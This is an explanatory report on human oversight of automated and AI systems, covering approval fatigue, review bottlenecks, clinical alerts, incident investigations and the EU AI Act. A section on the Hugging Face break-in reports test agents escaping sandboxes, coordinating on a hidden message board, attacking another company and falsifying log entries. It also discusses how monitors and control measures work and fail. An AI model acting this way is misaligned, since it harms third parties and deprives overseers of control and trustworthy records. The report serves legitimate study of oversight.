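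Somebody also has to find out how often the automated checker fails, and reading a sample of the actions it approves is a slow way to do this. If the checker catches 90% of the agent's four harmful actions a day, only about 1 in 10,000 of the approved actions is harmful. The clerk, reading 480 approved actions an afternoon, would see a harmful one about every 21 working days and might not recognise it.

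Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. The company could give its checker 100 actions that people have confirmed to be harmful. If the checker missed 10, its true miss rate for actions of that kind would probably be between 5% and 18%. The managers would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. People would have to choose the examples, because a set written by a similar AI could leave out the tricks that both models miss.

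## Records from AI systems in use

Experimenters plant the dangerous commands themselves, so they know which commands are dangerous. Companies that log real work have far more data, covering months of ordinary use, but usually nobody has labelled the harmful actions. The logs are therefore good evidence of how often people approve, interrupt or ignore a system, but it is hard to tell from them which harmful actions people miss. Many of the logs belong to the companies that sell the systems.

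### Approving and interrupting coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That means they approved 97%, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them if 999 in 1,000 were harmless.

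Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or set the program to stop prompting them about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some of these commands, and many of these rules effectively let the agent run anything. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have much less oversight than its policy suggests.

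Anthropic also compared harm in manual sessions, where users approve actions, with harm in automatic ones, where a classifier approves them. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

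This comparison is weak because users chose their own mode. Users who work on live databases may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and their agents' mistakes would do more damage in either mode.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also hide which mode is more dangerous. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 400 of 10,000 automatic ones, the same percentages would mean about 6 seriously harmful manual sessions and about 10 automatic ones, so automatic mode would be more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind of session it flagged. It also gives no figure for sessions with neither prompts nor a classifier, which would help show how much harm either kind of oversight prevents.

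The August report does not include false alarms, but the earlier post reports them for a previous version of the classifier. That version runs a quick check on each action, then a slower check on any action it flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 logged actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The overreaching ones were 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At the parts company, the quick check alone would stop about 340 harmless actions a day. Both together would stop 16, which the clerk could read in eight minutes, but their miss rate is more than twice as high.

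Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

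That is plausible but rather generous. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave about 91% of turns alone. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up was averaging about five a day, so these heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

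The agent's questions are another source of oversight. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where people might be most useful. A model made these classifications. It sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was, and it had no record of any later review in the customers' own systems. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, where people can usually undo a change, so the 0.8% doesn't apply to other work. At the parts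 company, just the emails that mention prices make up 6% of the agent's actions.

### Review bottlenecks

Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. These customers chose the mode, so some may have been more productive anyway. New uses are easier to attribute to the mode. For example, Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, when nobody is awake to approve each step. Its engineers still review the finished work in the morning, so approving fewer steps during the work leaves them more to review afterward.

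A mid-sized software company had this problem after June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

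| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Together, these figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but roughly nine times as many got no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. Human review also slowed the work. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for their size.

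He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although the number of such pull requests per developer rose. But they had no data on defects, incidents or how hard the new code will be to maintain, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company therefore knows much more about its gain in output than about its added risk.

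Even the gain is uncertain. The main estimate by He and colleagues, after allowing for company-wide trends, is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

Reviewers elsewhere may be doing even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code got through faster than those from core members. Some companies have deliberately stopped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid people to review code.

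### The cost of review

Companies rarely publish what they spend on checking an agent's work. He et al. found that monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, but this figure excludes reviewers' time.

In *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey estimates that for a banking agent that handles a customer service task, human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the costs that rise with use, and the AI model 20% to 25%. McKinsey also expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If both estimates applied to the same work and the cost of review rose in proportion to the number of runs reviewed, having people review every run would multiply the costs that rise with use by about four to eight.

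McKinsey publishes no dataset behind these estimates, and it sells advice on such projects. In its example of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with people overseeing the agents. The whole process can therefore cost much less than before even when oversight accounts for most of an agent's running costs.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its 3,000 cars give more than 400,000 rides and drive over 4 million miles a week. There is about one staff member on duty for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

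When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to any remote staff member who is free, and usually gets an answer within seconds. The staff don't watch the cars. They are neither in the loop nor on the loop in the usual sense, because the car determines when to involve them. As with an agent's clarifying questions, this works only if the system detects when it needs help.

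In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless lorries. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo replied that its staff also advise its cars, which can reject the advice. It wrote that a specially trained team can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training. Tesla gives its staff more power. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office, reports that they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

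All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo argued that the number of requests for help would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. Waymo could still publish how often a car follows human advice.

Waymo's staffing limits how much human help each ride can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride if they never pause. They also use that time to check whether cars are clean and to talk with the police after crashes. Human help must therefore be brief on average, but a few seconds of advice can still determine whether a car does something dangerous.

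Waymo says that, over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but harm is easier to measure for driverless cars than for software because serious crashes are hard to miss and human drivers provide a benchmark. The distance is too short to show much about deaths alone, because American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which implies only one or two expected deaths over the same distance with average drivers.

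The 90% figure covers the cars and the remote staff together, so it doesn't separately measure how much the staff contribute. The staff can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't prevent this.

Because Waymo does not put a safety driver in every car, it needs 70 people on duty instead of up to 3,000. Safety drivers may also fail to pay attention, as happened in Uber's fatal test crash in 2018.

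### Clinical alerts

Hospitals have much longer records of how people respond to automated warnings. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsuitable doses and drugs that interact. The software checks the person, the reverse of the arrangement at the parts company, but a doctor who sees a warning still has to judge whether it matters, as the clerk would if a classifier flagged a payment. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

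An override can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts at an American academic health centre's outpatient practices. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. The quality of these decisions varied greatly between kinds of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
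| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Allergy records often list mild reactions that needn't rule out a drug, which may explain some of the difference. A manager who looked only at override rates would think prescribers handled both kinds equally well.

Too many alerts make people less likely to act on any of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to a new alert as the months passed. This suggests that the number of alerts and how informative they are matter more than how long people have been receiving them.

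Hospitals can therefore sometimes improve oversight by interrupting people less. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same set of drug interaction warnings. One sorted them by severity, blocking the most dangerous combinations, interrupting prescribers for the moderate ones and showing the mildest without interrupting. Prescribers there accepted 29% of the moderate warnings. Prescribers at the other hospital, which didn't sort the warnings, accepted 10% of the moderate ones and only 34% of the most severe.

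The block is a form of control and probably the most valuable part of the design. But the researchers measured whether prescribers accepted warnings, not how many patients came to harm. Fewer interruptions clearly save time, but it is less clear how many injuries the better responses prevent.

Most of these warnings follow fixed rules, but alerts from a predictive model can be just as unreliable. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 18% of the stays. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases. A nurse who ignored most of its alerts would usually be right, but she would find it harder to notice the alerts for patients who did have sepsis.

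### Whether overseers lose their skill

People may also become worse at oversight because AI does the work that used to keep them in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. She may lose the experience she needs to notice a missing clause. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no field data on anyone losing a skill this way.

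The best-known field evidence is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues tested whether the 19 very experienced doctors had become worse at working without it. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

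| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, doctors would miss more growths whenever the system was unavailable, and they might also be less able to notice growths the system overlooked.

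However, the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.

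The results with AI give some support to these objections. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet these doctors had a lower detection rate with AI than they had earlier without it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain this, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have got used to the system's help and so looked less carefully, which would probably be easier to reverse. A better study would randomly choose which doctors got the AI and later test all of them without it.

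The World Economic Forum article recommends practicing regularly without AI, as pilots do by flying without the autopilot. If the parts company bought a classifier to flag suspicious invoices, the clerk could check one batch a week without seeing the classifier's flags.

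## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards. Their reports can show what oversight existed, which condition for effective oversight was missing (causal power, epistemic access, self-control or fitting intentions), how long the failure went unnoticed, and what the organisation changed afterwards. Company logs can cover thousands of approvals but may not explain why oversight failed on a particular day. Official investigators examined the two older cases below, but most of the evidence on the 2026 incidents comes from the company whose agents caused them.

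### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

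The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her by braking. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and left that to the operator in the driver's seat.

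The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The operator had causal power for nearly the whole trip, since she could brake or steer whenever she liked. She lacked epistemic access because she wasn't watching the road, and when she finally looked up, it was too late to use that power. Her inattention is harder to classify. The NTSB called it deliberate, but also a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Deliberate distraction suggests that her intentions were at fault, which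 a company can address through discipline, but complacency suggests that the job had worn down her self-control, and the company has to redesign the job to deal with that.

Uber also oversaw the operator by banning phones and pointing a camera at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. This operator's show had been streaming for about 40 minutes when the crash happened, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched the camera's video of her before then.

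Two other protections were no longer in place. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made note-taking easier, gave both jobs to one person and used the staff it saved to run more cars. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its brakes alone prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but the difference from the actual crash is large.

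Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. After the crash, engineers solved both problems within nine months. An ALARP assessment before testing would have required Uber to ask what that work would cost. Uber had no dedicated safety manager to raise such questions.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Each car again carried two people, and nobody sat at the wheel for more than four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's automatic braking switched on and allowed its own system to brake in any emergency. These last two changes are forms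 of control that work even if neither person in the car is paying attention.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, Uber should have expected one of its operators to fail eventually, and its own decisions arguably deserve more weight among the causes.

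### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes. Its software was ordinary automation, not AI, but its speed posed the same problem for human oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

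Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Orders that reached the eighth server activated old code, unused since 2003, that no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling. It made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool didn't show the limit, raise an alert or stop any orders, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have acted within a second or so, faster than any human reviewer could.

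Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but not what, so they lacked epistemic access. Somebody could presumably have disconnected the system anyway, but Knight had no procedure that specified when to do this. Technicians instead tried to repair it while it traded. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the losses worse. The staff faced the dilemma of a complex, tightly coupled system, because they needed time to investigate and every minute cost about $10 million.

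Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thought that monitoring them could have prevented the disaster. That is true in hindsight, but whether staff were careless depends on how many similar emails they received on days when nothing was wrong.

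Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, set limits and responded to incidents. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight could have done such a review earlier, after a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The parts company would make the same mistake if it responded to a forged invoice by only blocking that fraudster's account number.

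### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges deal with speed by using circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Except late in the afternoon, trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds.

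A circuit breaker halts trading whether the cause is a software fault or a sensible reaction to bad news, which gives people time to find out which it is before the damage grows. Sometimes the interruption itself seems to help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, prices in an important futures market stopped falling right after an automatic five-second pause. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate, so the pause more likely interrupted a spiral in which trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and gave buyers a chance to return.

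Trading halts block harmless trades along with harmful ones, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. On 24 August 2015, circuit breakers for individual securities halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for investors to work out what some funds were worth.

A circuit breaker's trigger also matters. Knight's error affected 154 stocks, but only 37 of them had price moves of more than 10% while Knight accounted for most of the trading. A breaker triggered by large price moves could have missed much of the problem, while one triggered by Knight's own positions would have caught it at once.

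At the parts company, the agent issues 740 refunds a day, or about 90 an hour over eight hours. Suppose the software suspends refunds once the agent has issued 200 in an hour, until the clerk has reviewed them. If the average refund is £40, a runaway fault could then pay out only about £8,000 before refunds stop, however fast the agent works. This limit would not catch a single forged invoice. Somebody would also have to decide in advance who may restart refunds and what they must check first.

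### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what they were capable of. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, set up a shared message board and eventually attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to pass the test.

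Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI was relying mainly on control, in the form of sandboxes. It also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

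| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | After repairs, the tests are running again and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
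| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the main attack began and more than seven weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. By then the victim, Hugging Face, had already announced the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

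Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The missing condition was epistemic access. Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't, so they treated it as a security fault, had it repaired and let the tests continue. Sterz and colleagues wrote their conditions for a single overseer, but in a large company oversight can fail when one team has the knowledge and another has the power.

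OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably too optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because the company had used its investigation to make the monitors better at detecting exactly this behaviour. It also gives no false alarm rate. An alert might also have led to nothing, as the observations in May did.

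One of the changes OpenAI made afterwards addresses this. When the most severe kind of alert arrives, the people on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Somebody now has to justify continuing a test, rather than justify stopping it. Thirty minutes would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face, but much too slow at Knight Capital. OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

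The company also made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, strengthened its sandboxes, and set clearer rules on who can stop a run and approve a restart. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which may prevent more trouble than another layer of monitoring would.

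OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it check its understanding of the incident. The researchers from METR and Redwood, who wrote their own report, spent six days at the company, took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of that report, says their agreement with OpenAI did not cover subjects including the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's own investigation. Their report therefore covers what the agents did, and the account of oversight, detection and response comes from OpenAI.

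There are reasons for caution even about the agents' conduct. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the researchers' report, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated. These were small trials, but a reviewer who depends on an agent's logs has to consider whether the agent can alter them.

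Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements in drafting the report. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because an aircraft manufacturer can't decline to be investigated after a crash. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry into AI incidents would need, among other things, interviews with staff, complete records and the ability to run the models involved.

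In June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. For about two months, the people who could have responded didn't know about it. The agent at the parts company can take more than 160,000 actions in two months.

### Pauses in training and testing

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped the tests involved and locked away the main model responsible. In August it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the new safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

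Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access, and that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI then said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

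These pauses are credible responses partly because they set the companies back. OpenAI mentions significant expense and delays to its research but gives no figures. It also judged for itself whether it had met the conditions for resuming. Outsiders cannot easily test whether a company is "confident", and a company that is losing ground to competitors has a reason to become confident early. Uber also made its own decision to resume, but only after an external review, and it came back with slower cars on a single short loop. Resuming on a smaller scale limits the damage if the company's confidence is misplaced.

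### Successes that nobody records

Accident reports start from cases where oversight failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks. Operators may have braked in time on many of those occasions, but the crash report contains no count of these interventions. The report would read much the same whether operators caught nine dangers or 999 for every one they missed.

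Uber found 18 operators using phones, but that count is not a reliable measure of how common phone use was. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone and mostly checked video after a complaint, so the true number could have been far higher.

Hindsight creates a similar problem with warnings. Investigators know which email or odd message mattered and can trace it back through the records, but the people at work that day had to pick it out from everything else they received. To judge whether Knight's staff or OpenAI's security team responded reasonably, we would need to know how many equally strange signals had turned out to mean nothing, because a company that stopped work for every such signal might get very little done.

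Successful interventions are sometimes recorded, mostly in tests. In a set of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, a human maintainer rejected malicious code. A maintainer, who decides which changes a software project accepts, is in a much easier position than Uber's operator was. She can read a change before it takes effect, and the project stays as it was if she does nothing, whereas the car kept going when the operator did nothing.

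The parts company could keep its own record of successes with little effort. Whenever the clerk stops a payment, she could note what made her suspicious and, after phoning the supplier, whether she was right. After a year the managers would know how many losses she had prevented and how many good payments she had delayed, but not how many bad payments she had missed.

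## Laws, standards and company policies

Governments and AI companies also write rules on how people should oversee AI systems and how much risk may remain. We can learn from these rules what somebody has demanded or been willing to accept, but little about what works. A company could probably satisfy most of them even if its overseer missed six out of seven dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

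### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Some apply to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and others to deployers, who use it in their work.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition updated in July 2026, requires providers to manage risk throughout an AI system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". They must first reduce risks through design, then add controls for those that design can't remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system against measures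 and probability thresholds defined in advance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. When a system identifies people at a distance, as facial recognition in a crowd does, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important because two people watching one screen did no better than one in Skitka's experiment.

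Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Knight Capital's staff had no comparable rule when the firm's software started buying shares by mistake.

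These requirements match most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer:

| Condition | Closest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can override an output or stop the system, and has the authority to do so |
| Epistemic access | She understands the system's abilities and limits and can interpret its output |
| Self-control | She is aware of automation bias and has the "necessary support" |
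| Fitting intentions | None |

The self-control requirement is the weakest of the three existing requirements. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to be aware of a bias, and point out that the system's design and the workplace also cause the bias. None of these three articles limits an overseer's workload. A bank could train a loan officer well, give her full authority and then send her 900 applications a day. A court might decide that she lacked the necessary support, but the bank can't know beforehand.

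### What "acceptable" leaves open

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges the residual risk or how. In practice the provider does so first, and a regulator may later disagree.

It is also unclear how much weight providers may give to cost. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain, the Commission's draft took the phrase "as far as possible" from the law on medical devices but left out that law's definition, under which reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP and so let manufacturers consider costs. The final Act instead requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible".

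Suppose a credit tool wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants, and three more months of work would bring this down to 1.9%. The work is technically feasible, so on a strict reading of Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider has to do it. But Article 9 also mentions an "appropriate balance" in how providers carry out their duties, which gives them an argument for stopping. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act together with the principles of precaution, proportionality and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). This would give providers a familiar way to decide when to stop, but courts don't have to adopt it.

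Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the danger comes mainly from how a particular deployer uses the system, the provider may be able to do little more than warn about it.

### Unfinished standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing technical standards that detail how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Many providers will therefore probably treat the standards as if they were binding.

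CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers who find no level in the Act must therefore set their own. This is reasonable because the draft covers both exam-marking software and systems that help run a power grid, and no single number would suit both. The draft also requires separate criteria for the overall residual risk, and an annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. But a provider with lax criteria could follow the whole process and still accept a large risk.

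The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to run its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply as a harmonised standard.

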